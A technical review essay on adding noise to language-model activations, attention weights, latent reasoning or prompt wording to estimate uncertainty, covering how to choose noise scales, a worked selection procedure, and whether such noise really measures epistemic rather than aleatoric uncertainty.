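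The score would need to beat some alternatives that need little compute. One is to sample only the final answer's tokens, without noise in the reasoning. Another is a linear probe. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained one to predict whether CODI would be right if it stopped reasoning and answered at once, and it reached an AUROC of 84% on the GPT-2 version and 76% on the Llama version. The model's confidence during reasoning may be a poor guide. *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that in most cases, latent reasoning that led to a wrong answer had fewer low-confidence steps than latent reasoning that led to a right one.

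Comparing noisy latent reasoning with the same base model reasoning in words, at equal running time, would settle whether noise can replace token sampling. In You, Li and colleagues' timings, one COCONUT answer took 0.05 seconds and one written solution took 0.4 seconds. About eight noisy latent paths therefore take as long as one written solution, and they would have to detect errors as well as that solution and its token probabilities do.

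## How large should the noise be?

If the noise is too small, every run gives the same answer, so every question gets an uncertainty score of zero. If it is too large, the model's answers become incoherent, and easy questions look as uncertain as hard ones.

The earlier two-token example shows both ends. Three layers each add the same random vector to two competing logits, with every number drawn from between 0 and α. If the gap between the logits is g, the chance that the second token overtakes the first is

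½ (1 − g/(3α))²

as long as 3α is larger than g, and zero otherwise. Suppose a gap of 0.1 stands for a question where the model is guessing, and a gap of 1.0 for one where it has learned the answer.

| α | Chance of a switch, gap 0.1 | Chance of a switch, gap 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.07 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | 47% |

A consistency score separates the two questions best with noise of around 0.3. It can't separate them at 0.03 and barely separates them at 10. In this example the strongest noise only turns the choice into a coin toss, but in a real model it would also garble the text.

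*TokUR* found a similar pattern with noise in the attention weights of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Average uncertainty on GSM8K rose steadily with σ, then jumped once σ passed about 0.2, and too much noise made error detection worse. With very weak noise, the version of the score that measures only disagreement between noisy copies added little to the answer's ordinary log-likelihood. The team chose σ = 0.1.

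The harm from weak noise depends on the uncertainty score. If noise is the only source of variation, too little gives an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance. If the user adds noise on top of token sampling, as Liu and colleagues recommend, too little gives the same result as token sampling alone. Rescoring doesn't need any answer to change, which is why Wen and colleagues could use a σ of only 0.001 in the embeddings. Even then, rounding can remove noise that is too small. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, adding 0.003 to an activation of 1.0 gives a sum that rounds back to 1.0.

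For the upper end, Mi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to keep noise mild. Let Z be a noisy prediction of a number whose true value is Y. Let V be the variance of the noisy predictions, and C the distance between their average and the truth. Then for any margin t larger than C,

Pr(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ V / (t − C)²

For a margin of 1, with V = 0.04 and C = 0.2, the chance of an error that large is at most about 6%. If stronger noise raises V to 0.16 and C to 0.6, the bound rises to 100% and is uninformative. C can't be calculated without knowing the truth, so the method ranks predictions by V alone, which gives the same order as the bound only if C is similar for all of them. In the image experiments, variance tracked error best where the noise had hardly increased the error. The theorem covers numerical predictions, so it is only an analogy for written answers.

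### Putting noise scales in the same units

Some papers report the standard deviation of their noise, and others report the upper end, α, of a uniform range. The table converts between the two using the earlier formulas, which give a uniform range a mean of α/2 and a standard deviation of α/√12. The root mean square measures the typical size of the noise, including the contribution from its mean.

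| Noise | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Uniform, 0 to 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.02 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The standard deviation is the better figure for comparing methods, because only the part of the noise that varies can make answers differ. Two of Liu and colleagues' tests on CSQA support this. Both used Llama-3.2-3B, which has an AUROC of 70.72% without noise. In the first, they replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, cut off at 0 and α. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.2 points at any of four noise scales, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

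In the second test, they removed the constant push by drawing the noise from −0.045 to 0.045 instead of 0 to 0.09, which kept the standard deviation at 0.026. The AUROC was 72.27% with no push and 72.83% with it, a gap about as large as the margin of error. They also found that zero-mean noise didn't reduce accuracy at larger scales. The push therefore seems to contribute little, and zero-mean noise is the safer choice for anyone trying a wide range of scales.

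The disturbance also depends on how many layers receive noise, so two experiments with the same α can disturb a model by very different amounts. For example, adding a shared vector with α = 0.07 in 12 layers produces a total standard deviation of about 0.24 in each coordinate of the residual stream, ignoring how later blocks change it.

### Why one value cannot serve every model

The effect of noise with a given σ depends on the size of the activations it is added to, so σ cannot be interpreted without knowing that size. Each block in a modern transformer first normalises its input vector. In Llama models, this means dividing the vector by its root mean square and multiplying each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling every embedding as it enters the model, and the output of every block, would double the residual stream everywhere. Normalisation would cancel the doubling, so the model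 would make practically the same predictions, but noise with the same σ would have half the effect.

The same applies to the layers of one model. Lower layers should need less noise, because their activations are usually smaller and noise added there passes through more layers.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, makes the widest comparison between models. They showed each model two sentences, added Gaussian noise to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer while the model read one of them, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. They set the bottom of each model's range of σ at the last value they tried before its accuracy moved away from 50%. To find the top, they perturbed one of two sentences in the same way but asked an easy question about their content, such as which one was about animals,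 and took the last σ before accuracy fell below 95%.

| Model | Bottom of range (σ) | Top of range (σ) | Top ÷ bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 3.3 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
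| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.9 |

The top of the range is 68 times higher for Seed-OSS-36B than for Mistral-Small-24B, and no single σ is within range for more than three of the eight models. Noise that Qwen3-32B can't locate would leave Llama3.1-8B unable to answer easy questions reliably. Neither size nor family predicts the range well, since Qwen3.8-27B tolerates much less noise than the smaller Qwen3-14B. Each range is narrow, so a search that multiplies σ by ten at each step could miss it.

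The dropout results from the same experiment suggest that most of this spread comes from differences in activation size. Dropout at rate p, with the surviving activations scaled up to compensate, changes each activation by a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times its own size, so it adjusts to the model automatically. The highest tolerable rates ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, which correspond to relative disturbances of 0.92 and 2.5. These differ by a factor of less than 3, compared with 68 for noise of a fixed size.

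These ranges show roughly how far apart two models' best settings could be, but they don't directly give a noise scale for estimating uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed one sentence of about 15 tokens in every layer, whereas Liu and colleagues normally add noise at every token but only in the upper layers.

### Choosing the noise scale with labelled questions

For each model and dataset, Liu and colleagues tried six values of α and kept the one that worked best on validation questions, which are labelled questions meant for tuning. These are the values they chose.

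| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Mistral's best value is seven times larger on CSQA than on TriviaQA, which differences between models can't explain. The task may matter, since noise has more chances to change something in a long solution, but GSM8K doesn't consistently need the least noise, as that explanation would imply. AUROC may also change so little across the grid that chance often determines which value is best. Two of the best values, 0.01 for Mistral and 0.11 for Gemma, are at the ends of the grid, so a value outside it might have worked better.

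For Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA, the choice of α did matter. AUROC was 71.14% at α = 0.03, 71.23% at 0.05, 72.32% at 0.07 and 72.83% at 0.09, so the gain at 0.03 was only a fifth of the gain at 0.09.

Picking the best of six settings also makes the result look better than it is. If all six were equally good and each measured AUROC had an independent error of 0.5 points, the highest score would on average be 0.6 points too high. For comparison, the average gain from noise on TriviaQA was only about 1 point. Tuning and testing on separate questions avoids this problem. The reported CSQA results come from the validation set of 1,221 questions, so if tuning also used those questions, the gains are somewhat inflated.

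The search confirmed that lower layers need less noise. The best α on CSQA was 0.05 for the upper layers and 0.01 for both the middle and lower layers. Liu and colleagues used 0.005 when they added noise to all the layers at once. This gave the highest AUROC of the four options, 70.68%, but only slightly. The middle and lower layers might have done better with even less noise, since 0.01 was the smallest value the search tried for separate groups of layers.

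Noise in the attention outputs of the upper layers also worked best at 0.01, which is less expected. Attention outputs and MLP outputs go into the same residual stream, half a layer apart, so the model's sensitivity can't easily explain a fivefold difference in the best α. The difference looks more like another sign that chance affects the choice of α.

The best noise scale also depends on temperature, so a scale tuned at one temperature may be wrong at another. In a sweep on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B-chat, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise no longer improved AUROC, but adding noise at 0.8 did. This is evidence that noise does something a higher temperature doesn't, at least for that model and dataset.

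Choosing the noise level by AUROC alone can be misleading, because noise might improve the ranking of answers while making the answers worse. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA, with seven values of α from 0 to 0.2. They found that several values beat no noise on both measures, and concluded that the exact choice isn't critical within a moderate range. At α = 0.09, accuracy was 72.52%, compared with 72.11% without noise. Accuracy with noise matters even if the user sees only the ordinary answer, because a drop is a warning that the noise is starting to disrupt the model.

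### Scaling noise to the activations

Setting the noise as a fraction of the measured activation size accounts for differences in that size. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, drawing noise from between 0 and 0.3s, where s is the magnitude of the activations. This gives a standard deviation of about 9% of s. They tuned the factor 0.3 once, on validation questions from all three datasets together.

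| | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 76.53 | 70.72 | 77.40 |
| Scaled noise, one setting | 79.94 | 71.86 | 78.35 |
| Fixed α, tuned for each dataset | 82.70 | 72.83 | 78.49 |

The scaled version achieves about 55% of the tuned version's gain on GSM8K and CSQA, and 87% on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues present this as a trade-off for tuning once per model instead of once per dataset. But the separately tuned values of α for this model were 0.09 on both GSM8K and CSQA, and 0.07 on TriviaQA. A fixed α of 0.09 would also have required choosing only one setting, and it would have matched the tuned results exactly on GSM8K and CSQA. The loss of 2.8 points on GSM8K must therefore come from the scaling or from a poor choice of factor.

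One possible cause is that activation size varies from token to token. If the noise scales with it, the noise vector changes during an answer and no longer amounts to one fixed change in the model's parameters. Measuring s in advance and fixing it for each layer would avoid this.

Scaling is attractive mainly because one factor might work for many models, but a test on a single model can't show whether it does. Jerge and Evans used one relative scale for five models, but they added the noise to only one hidden state.

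### Can a model tell that noise is there?

The experiment with two sentences also raises the possibility that a model's answers vary partly because it detects the noise and reacts to it, and not only because it is uncertain about the answer.

Fornasiere and colleagues tested this more directly by showing models a single sentence and asking whether a perturbation had been applied. Without a perturbation, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With noise at the top of each model's range, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. Llama3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B were much less reliable at reporting the noise. The noise wasn't simply pushing models towards "yes", because when the question was something like whether the sentence was in French, no model wrongly answered yes more than 17.1% of the time.

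These experiments don't show that noisy answers are mostly reactions to noise. Only one sentence of the prompt was noisy, so the model could compare it with clean text. Liu and colleagues' method adds noise to every token, which leaves no clean text for comparison. The models also picked from fixed options instead of writing their own answers. A useful follow-up would be to add noise to the whole prompt and check whether models start to hedge, refuse or comment on their own processing. A consistency score would count such responses as disagreement, even on questions the model can answer well.

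### Limits that need few labels or none

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, set the noise scale by a simple rule, which is to use as much noise as the model can tolerate. They add it to a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts a model's weights for a particular task. They look for

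the largest σ such that |L(σ) − L(0)| ≤ ε

where L(σ) is the model's performance under noise on a set of "anchor" questions, averaged over draws, and ε is the tolerance. They allow a change of 0.3% when L is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers, and 1% when it is accuracy.

A binary search finds the noise size by halving the range at each step. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark that includes this method, starts with a range of 0.001 to 0.2. The search first tries a value near 0.1, then continues in the lower half if performance has changed too much and in the upper half otherwise. After seven steps, the remaining range is less than 0.002 wide.

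Shi and colleagues take the largest σ because all weight settings that explain the data about equally well are plausible models, and a smaller σ would leave some of them out. They prove that, under certain conditions, their search is equivalent to a standard form of approximate Bayesian inference.

An adapter's effect depends on the product of two matrices, B and A, so doubling B and halving A leaves it unchanged. But the same change would double the effect of noise added to A, because B multiplies that noise. One method therefore divides the noise in each direction by the factor by which B will multiply it, so that a given σ has the same effect however the adapter splits its size between the two matrices.

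The accuracy version has two weaknesses when applied to activation noise. First, it rules out improvements larger than the tolerance. On GSM8K, noise with α = 0.07 raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 23.64% to 24.09%, a relative increase of 1.9%, so a 1% tolerance would reject a setting that improved both accuracy and error detection. Second, the tolerance is very small, because 1% of that accuracy is about three questions out of 1,319. It makes more sense to limit only losses in accuracy, and to set the limit no smaller than the measurement error.

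Shi and colleagues suggest doing without labels by either tracking a property of the model's internal representations, such as their average length, or treating the model's own noise-free answers as correct. The second option works badly for a consistency score if the tolerance stays at 1% of answers. If at most 1% of noisy answers differ from the original, ten runs give an average of at most 0.1 changed answers per question, so no more than 10% of questions can show any disagreement. For a model that gets 30% of the questions wrong, two thirds of the wrong answers would still tie with the right ones even if every disagreement fell on a wrong answer, so the AUROC could not exceed 67%. True labels avoid this problem because wrong answers can change into other wrong answers without affecting accuracy, and a consistency score detects wrong answers through those changes.

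A better label-free check uses questions so easy that the right answers are known in advance. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote such questions themselves and used them to set the top of each range in their table.

An activation plateau, a region around an activation in which small random changes barely alter the output, can set a lower limit on the noise. Greedy answers always have a plateau, because they don't change until the noise closes the gap between the top two tokens. The token probabilities may not stay flat in the same way. If they respond smoothly, doubling a small σ should roughly quadruple the variance of a token's log-probability. If they have a plateau, the variance would stay near zero at first and then grow much faster than that. A user can check which pattern holds, without labels, by rescoring a few dozen answers at several noise scales.

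The bottom of each range in Fornasiere and colleagues' table looks like the edge of a plateau, and for some models accuracy changed so abruptly that they repeated the test with smaller steps. But this is weak evidence of a plateau, because their measure depends only on which option has the higher probability and can jump even when the probabilities change smoothly.

### A worked selection procedure

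Suppose someone wants to detect the errors of an 8-billion-parameter model by adding noise under greedy decoding. The first four steps need no labelled questions from the task.

1. Fix everything that affects the best noise scale, including the layers, the type of block, the temperature and the number of answers. Use zero-mean noise, with one vector per answer.
2. Run about a hundred ordinary questions without noise and record the root mean square, s, of the activations that the noise will disturb. Suppose it is 0.2.
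3. Set up a grid of standard deviations that doubles at each step, such as 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% of s. This gives 0.004, 0.008, 0.016, 0.032 and 0.064.
4. Discard any scale at which almost no answers change, and any at which the model starts to fail very easy questions.
5. Label the model's noise-free answers to about 500 questions as right or wrong, and compute the AUROC of the answer entropy at each remaining scale. Choose the smallest scale whose AUROC is close to the best.
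6. Measure the AUROC at that scale on new labelled questions, and report this figure.

Invented results for the grid might look like this.

| σ | Questions with any disagreement | Easy questions right | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 1% | 100% | discarded |
| 0.008 | 15% | 100% | 61% |
| 0.016 | 40% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.032 | 65% | 96% | 71% |
| 0.064 | 98% | 70% | discarded |

The choice here would be 0.016. If 150 of the 500 answers are wrong, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the extra point at 0.032 is well within that margin. The weaker noise also keeps the model closer to its normal behaviour. Uniform noise with the same standard deviation would have a range of width 0.016 × √12, or about 0.055, running from −0.028 to 0.028.

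Labelling the noise-free answers keeps the labels the same at every noise scale. If the user adds noise on top of token sampling, the grid should also include σ = 0, in case noise doesn't help.

Someone with no labelled questions can stop after the fourth step and use a scale from the middle of the remaining scales. Noise of that size will change some answers without breaking the model, but only labelled questions can show whether the answers that change are more often wrong.

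## What kind of uncertainty does the noise measure?

Liu and colleagues got better at detecting wrong answers by adding noise to the activations. They attribute the improvement to capturing epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data would reduce. But a score can detect wrong answers well without measuring what it is meant to measure, and some steps in their Bayesian argument are much stronger than others.

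### Averaging over plausible models

Training ends with one setting of a model's parameters, but many other settings would have explained the training data about as well. If D is the training data and ω is a setting of the parameters, Bayes' rule gives each setting a weight:

p(ω | D) ∝ p(D | ω) × p(ω)

Here p(D | ω) is the probability of the training data under that setting, and p(ω) is how plausible the setting was beforehand. These weights form the posterior distribution. A Bayesian prediction of the answer y to a question x averages over it:

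p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Suppose we average a model's predictions under three settings, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the birth year of an obscure chemist, each setting gives a different year with near certainty. The average assigns the three years probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it is uncertain even though the individual predictions are not. For Darwin's birth year, all three settings give 1809, and the average is certain too. The disagreement about the chemist is epistemic uncertainty because more text about him or her would remove it.

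Nobody can compute this posterior for a large language model. Researchers usually approximate it with a simpler distribution, q(ω), which they fit to the posterior by further training. Liu and colleagues instead choose q directly, without fitting it. They let the biases of the MLP blocks in the chosen layers vary within a range of width α and fix every other parameter at its trained value. Each noise vector then corresponds to one model drawn from q. To justify a narrow q, they cite earlier work showing that such distributions narrow as training data grow, and language models have very large training sets.

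This is a reason for q to be narrow, but it doesn't determine q's shape. A real posterior is narrow in the directions that the data constrain tightly and wide in the others. Suppose a simple model has one weight per fact, and 10,000 training examples bear on one fact and 4 on another. If each example has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 for the first weight and 1/√4 = 0.5 for the second. Noise of equal width on both weights adds the same spread to both predictions, so it erases the difference in epistemic uncertainty between the two facts.

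Liu and colleagues choose the value of α that works best on validation questions, so it doesn't come from the training data either. They describe q as centred on the trained weights, but their uniform range starts at those weights, which puts the trained model at a corner of the distribution. Their zero-mean version, which did almost as well, fits the description better.

### One model per answer, or one per token

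The Bayesian formula uses a single ω for the whole answer. It therefore applies when the noise stays fixed throughout the answer, which amounts to changing a bias, but not when the noise is redrawn at every token.

The two procedures can assign different probabilities to the same answer. Suppose two altered models, A and B, are equally likely, and an answer consists of two tokens. A gives each token a probability of 0.9, and B gives each a probability of 0.1.

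- With one model per answer, the probability of the answer is ½(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41.
- With a new model at each token, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The difference arises because the first token is evidence about which model is generating the text. After it appears, A is nine times as likely as B, so the second token has a probability of 0.82. Redrawing the noise before the second token discards this evidence and leaves the probability at 0.5.

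*TokUR* adds noise to attention weights and redraws it at every token. Liu and colleagues instead use one model for each whole answer, so *TokUR* goes too far when it justifies redrawing by saying that this is incompatible with writing token by token. *TokUR* also compares redrawing at every token with using one model per answer on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and finds that redrawing is better for picking good answers from a large batch. This is a practical reason to redraw, but it doesn't make the result an average over fixed models.

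### From weight noise to bias noise

Biases are a tiny share of a network's parameters, so Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that bias noise has much the same effect as weight noise. Before the nonlinear function, one output of a layer is Σ θ(j)h(j) + γ, where h(j) are the incoming values, θ(j) their weights and γ the bias. Adding the same random number ε to every weight gives

Σ (θ(j) + ε) h(j) + γ = Σ θ(j)h(j) + (γ + ε Σ h(j))

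The noise now changes the bias by ε Σ h(j). If Σ h(j) is about the same for all inputs, as they assume, this change is roughly constant.

The algebra is correct, but it covers an unusual kind of weight noise, in which the same random number shifts all of an output's incoming weights. If each weight has its own ε(j), the disturbance is Σ ε(j)h(j). The table compares the two kinds of noise for an output with two incoming values, where the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.03.

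| Incoming values | Spread with shared noise | Spread with independent noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.085 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 0.085 |

Shared noise cancels completely when the incoming values add up to zero, while independent noise depends only on their squares.

Weight noise and bias noise differ more in how they affect separate positions in the text. Independent weight noise causes disturbances at two positions whose covariance is proportional to h · h′, the dot product of the incoming vectors, so the disturbances are about as similar as the vectors. A single fixed change to the weights can therefore affect each token differently. Bias noise can produce only models that add the same vector at every position, whereas models trained on different samples of text would probably differ most in what they had stored about particular facts. Fixed activation noise is still exactly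 equivalent to a changed bias, but the equivalence does not extend to weights.

### Splitting a token's uncertainty in two

*TokUR*, first posted in May 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, avoids the problem by perturbing weights directly. It alters the query and key matrices in every attention layer, which determine how much each position draws on the earlier ones. Each matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

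U′ contains the matrix's eight strongest output directions, found by singular value decomposition. The entries of ε are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ = 0.1. For an input vector h, the disturbance is U′(εᵀh), a random movement along each of the eight directions with standard deviation σ‖h‖. This disturbance varies with the input, as weight noise should, but requires far fewer random numbers than adding noise to every weight.

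The model first writes its answer without noise. Noisy copies of the model, two by default, then give their own probability distributions for each token, and the method splits the uncertainty as follows, with H for entropy:

total = H(average distribution)

aleatoric = average of H(each distribution)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part is the same quantity that Kim and colleagues compute for silenced attention heads. Here are three cases with two possible tokens and two noisy copies.

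| Probability of the first token in each copy | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The score for an answer is the sum over its tokens. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.2-1B on three sets of mathematics problems, of which DeepScaleR is the hardest.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
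| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rival in the main comparison | 71.8 | 75.7 | 71.9 |
| *TokUR*, aleatoric | 80.6 | 75.0 | 83.5 |
| *TokUR*, epistemic | 79.7 | 71.8 | 82.9 |
| Length of the answer alone | 76.3 | 65.7 | 78.7 |
| Log-probability, summed over tokens | 79.4 | 73.7 | 82.6 |
| *TokUR*, epistemic, averaged over tokens | 61.6 | 66.0 | 62.1 |

Most of the lead comes from answer length, because long answers are wrong more often and a score summed over tokens is higher for them. The strongest competing methods in the main comparison use averages, which don't have this advantage. Summed log-probability, which does have it and needs no noise, comes within about 1.5 points of the aleatoric score on every dataset and beats the epistemic score on GSM8K.

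If wrong answers come from gaps in knowledge and the labels are right, the epistemic part should find errors best. Across four models and these three sets, it has a higher AUROC than the aleatoric part in only one of twelve comparisons. A test of factual writing fits this prediction even less well. For Qwen2.5-3B, 52.4% of the claims in its texts were correct. Keeping only the half of the texts with the lowest aleatoric scores raised this to 61.5%, but keeping the half with the lowest epistemic scores lowered it to 45.3%.

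The epistemic part is better than the aleatoric part for choosing between answers to the same question. The team drew 64 answers to each MATH500 problem, averaged the scores over each answer's tokens, kept the 10% of answers with the best averages, and took a majority vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 60.9% using the epistemic score and 59.4% using the aleatoric score. With the 1B model, it was 35.4% and 33.6%. On GSM8K the two scores were practically tied.

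The formula itself partly explains why the two parts behave so similarly. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the first with probability p, and the noise shifts its log-odds by a small random amount with standard deviation s. Then

epistemic ≈ ½ p(1 − p) s²

For the same s, the "epistemic uncertainty" is 25 times as high at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The aleatoric part is also highest at p = 0.5, so the two tend to rise and fall together. Because s is roughly proportional to σ, doubling σ roughly quadruples the "epistemic uncertainty", even though neither the model nor its training data has changed.

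### Would the spread shrink with more data?

Ian Osband made a related objection to dropout in a 2016 workshop paper. Epistemic uncertainty must shrink as data accumulate, but the spread that dropout produces need not. Suppose someone estimates a single number from n measurements, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and the estimate stays close to 2 as n grows. Dropout at rate p gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 2√(p/(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on n.

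| Measurements | Posterior | Dropout at 10% | Added noise, σ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.1 |

The objection applies equally to noise whose width a user sets. At σ = 0.1, the noise matches the posterior for 100 measurements, but only by coincidence.

A rule for choosing σ could restore the link to the data, but the existing rules don't. Shi and colleagues look for the largest σ that keeps average performance within a fixed tolerance. A posterior depends on the total fit to all n data points, not the average, so to match one, the tolerance on the average loss would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

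The best reply is that a fixed spread in the parameters doesn't imply a fixed spread in the answers. Training on more examples of a fact tends to widen the gap between the right token's logit and those of its competitors. If the noise changes that gap with a standard deviation of 0.5, it reverses a gap of 0.2 about 34% of the time and a gap of 2 about 0.003% of the time. Disagreement between noisy answers could therefore fall as the training data grows, even if α stays the same. This reply doesn't apply to the single-number example, because there the parameter is also the output.

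The reply works for questions with one right answer but not for the fruit question. Suppose people who name a fruit say "apple" and "banana" equally often. With unlimited data, the gap between the two logits would go to zero, and the slightest noise would then flip the greedy choice half the time. Answer entropy would stay at 0.69, its maximum for two answers, even though the model would have no epistemic uncertainty left.

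Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their test of noise without token sampling, aiming to eliminate aleatoric uncertainty. But greedy decoding removes only the random draw, so near-ties between tokens remain. *TokUR*'s split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty handles near-ties much better. If noise shifts the log-odds of "apple" by about 0.1 in a near-tie, the epistemic part is only about 0.001.

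### Changing the question instead

Rewording the prompt disturbs a model without any access to its activations, so it works with closed commercial models too. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, who are a different team from Gao, Hu and colleagues, ask a model to paraphrase a question, get an answer to each version, and compare those answers with the original one. The confidence score is

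c = Σ w(i) s(y(0), y(i)) / Σ w(i)

where s is the similarity between the original answer y(0) and the answer y(i), and w(i) is the similarity between the two wordings. Drastic rewordings therefore count for less.

One example question asks whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so sampling again would nearly always have repeated the mistake. Four rewordings of the question produced two "Yes" answers and two "No" answers, which lowered the confidence to 50%.

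Gao and colleagues' method cut expected calibration error by half on average across five models, compared with existing methods. They attribute the improvement to measuring epistemic uncertainty, but their method can also raise the temperature. All five tuning runs for GPT-4 on one dataset selected a temperature of 1.0 or 2.0, above the usual 0.7. Extra randomness of any kind makes answers agree less, which lowers confidence, and the baseline was overconfident. Some of the improvement may therefore come from added randomness rather than from rewording the prompt.

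Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, also use paraphrases, nine per question, and sample several answers to each. They make one table of the similarities between wordings and one of the similarities between answers, scale each row to add up to 1, and multiply the answer table by the wording table. If d(i) are the diagonal entries of the product, the score is

−Σ d(i) log d(i)

Suppose ten wordings, including the original, all have a pairwise similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, each d(i) is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers are completely unrelated, each d(i) is 0.122 and the score is 2.57. But if every pair of wordings has a similarity of 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. The method therefore needs wordings that differ noticeably, which fits the team's finding that more varied wordings improve its AUROC.

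With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the method scored AUROCs between 69.5% and 78.8% on five datasets, higher than every earlier method in the comparison. The margins of error are about 5 points, so only the lead on MMLU is clear, at 78.0% against 64.8%. The MMLU score fell to 60.4% with a single answer per wording, so much of that lead depends on sampling several answers for each wording.

Song and colleagues also prove a result about why rewording is informative. They treat the truth and the model as smooth functions, f and f̂, that each give one number. If random changes of size σ move the input only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, then

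variance of f̂ ≈ σ² ‖∇f̂‖² sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients of f̂ and f. A model whose gradient points the same way as the truth's has θ = 0, and its output doesn't vary. Ordinary random noise also moves the input in directions that should change the answer, so its variance is σ²‖∇f̂‖², without the sine. Even a perfect model would have a positive score. This is an advantage of paraphrases over noise in the embeddings, provided that the paraphrases really do keep the meaning. The result concerns error, though, and an error is epistemic only if more data would have prevented it.

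Liu and colleagues tested two methods on Llama-3.2-3B: shuffling the worked examples in the prompt and adding noise to the activations. They measured the AUROC with each method alone and with both together.

| | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token sampling only | 76.53 | 70.72 | 77.40 |
| With shuffled examples | 76.10 | 72.07 | 78.33 |
| With activation noise | 82.70 | 72.83 | 78.49 |
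| With both | 82.84 | 72.98 | 79.20 |

Combining noise with shuffling did best on all three datasets, which the paper presents as confirmation that the two methods complement each other. But on GSM8K and CSQA, adding shuffling to noise gains only about 0.15 points, well within the margin of error. On CSQA, shuffling alone gains 1.35 points and noise alone gains 2.11, which would add up to 3.46 if the gains were independent, but the combined gain is 2.26. The gains nearly add up only on TriviaQA. Even there, the two methods could complement each other while measuring the same kind of uncertainty, because combining two imperfect measurements of the same quantity can reduce the error.

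### The same operation under different labels

The literature has no agreed rule for which disturbances measure which uncertainty.

| Change | Label | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording the prompt | Epistemic | Gao and colleagues, Song and colleagues |
| Shuffling the examples in the prompt | Aleatoric | Liu and colleagues |
| Raising the temperature | Epistemic | Gao and colleagues |
| Sampling tokens at a fixed temperature | Aleatoric | Liu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, Song and colleagues |
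| Noise in activations, fixed for the answer | Epistemic | Liu and colleagues |
| Noise in latent reasoning vectors, redrawn at each step | Aleatoric | You and colleagues |
| Dropout, redrawn at each step | Epistemic | You and colleagues |

Liu and colleagues even cite *SPUQ* as an example of a method that addresses aleatoric uncertainty, the opposite of how its inventors describe it.

*SPUQ*'s view fits the usual definition better. The question of which of two musicians will turn 60 first has one right answer, and a model with enough data would give it however the question was worded. Such a model's answer also wouldn't depend on the order of the worked examples. Changing a prompt would reveal aleatoric uncertainty if the original question were ambiguous and the new versions resolved the ambiguity in different ways, but none of these methods is designed to do that.

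The Gaussian noise that You and colleagues add is aleatoric, they say, because its variance depends only on σ and not on the model's parameters. By that reasoning, the noise that Liu and colleagues add would be aleatoric too, since its variance depends only on α. But the experimenter chooses σ and α, so these values don't measure ambiguity in the question or a shortage of training data.

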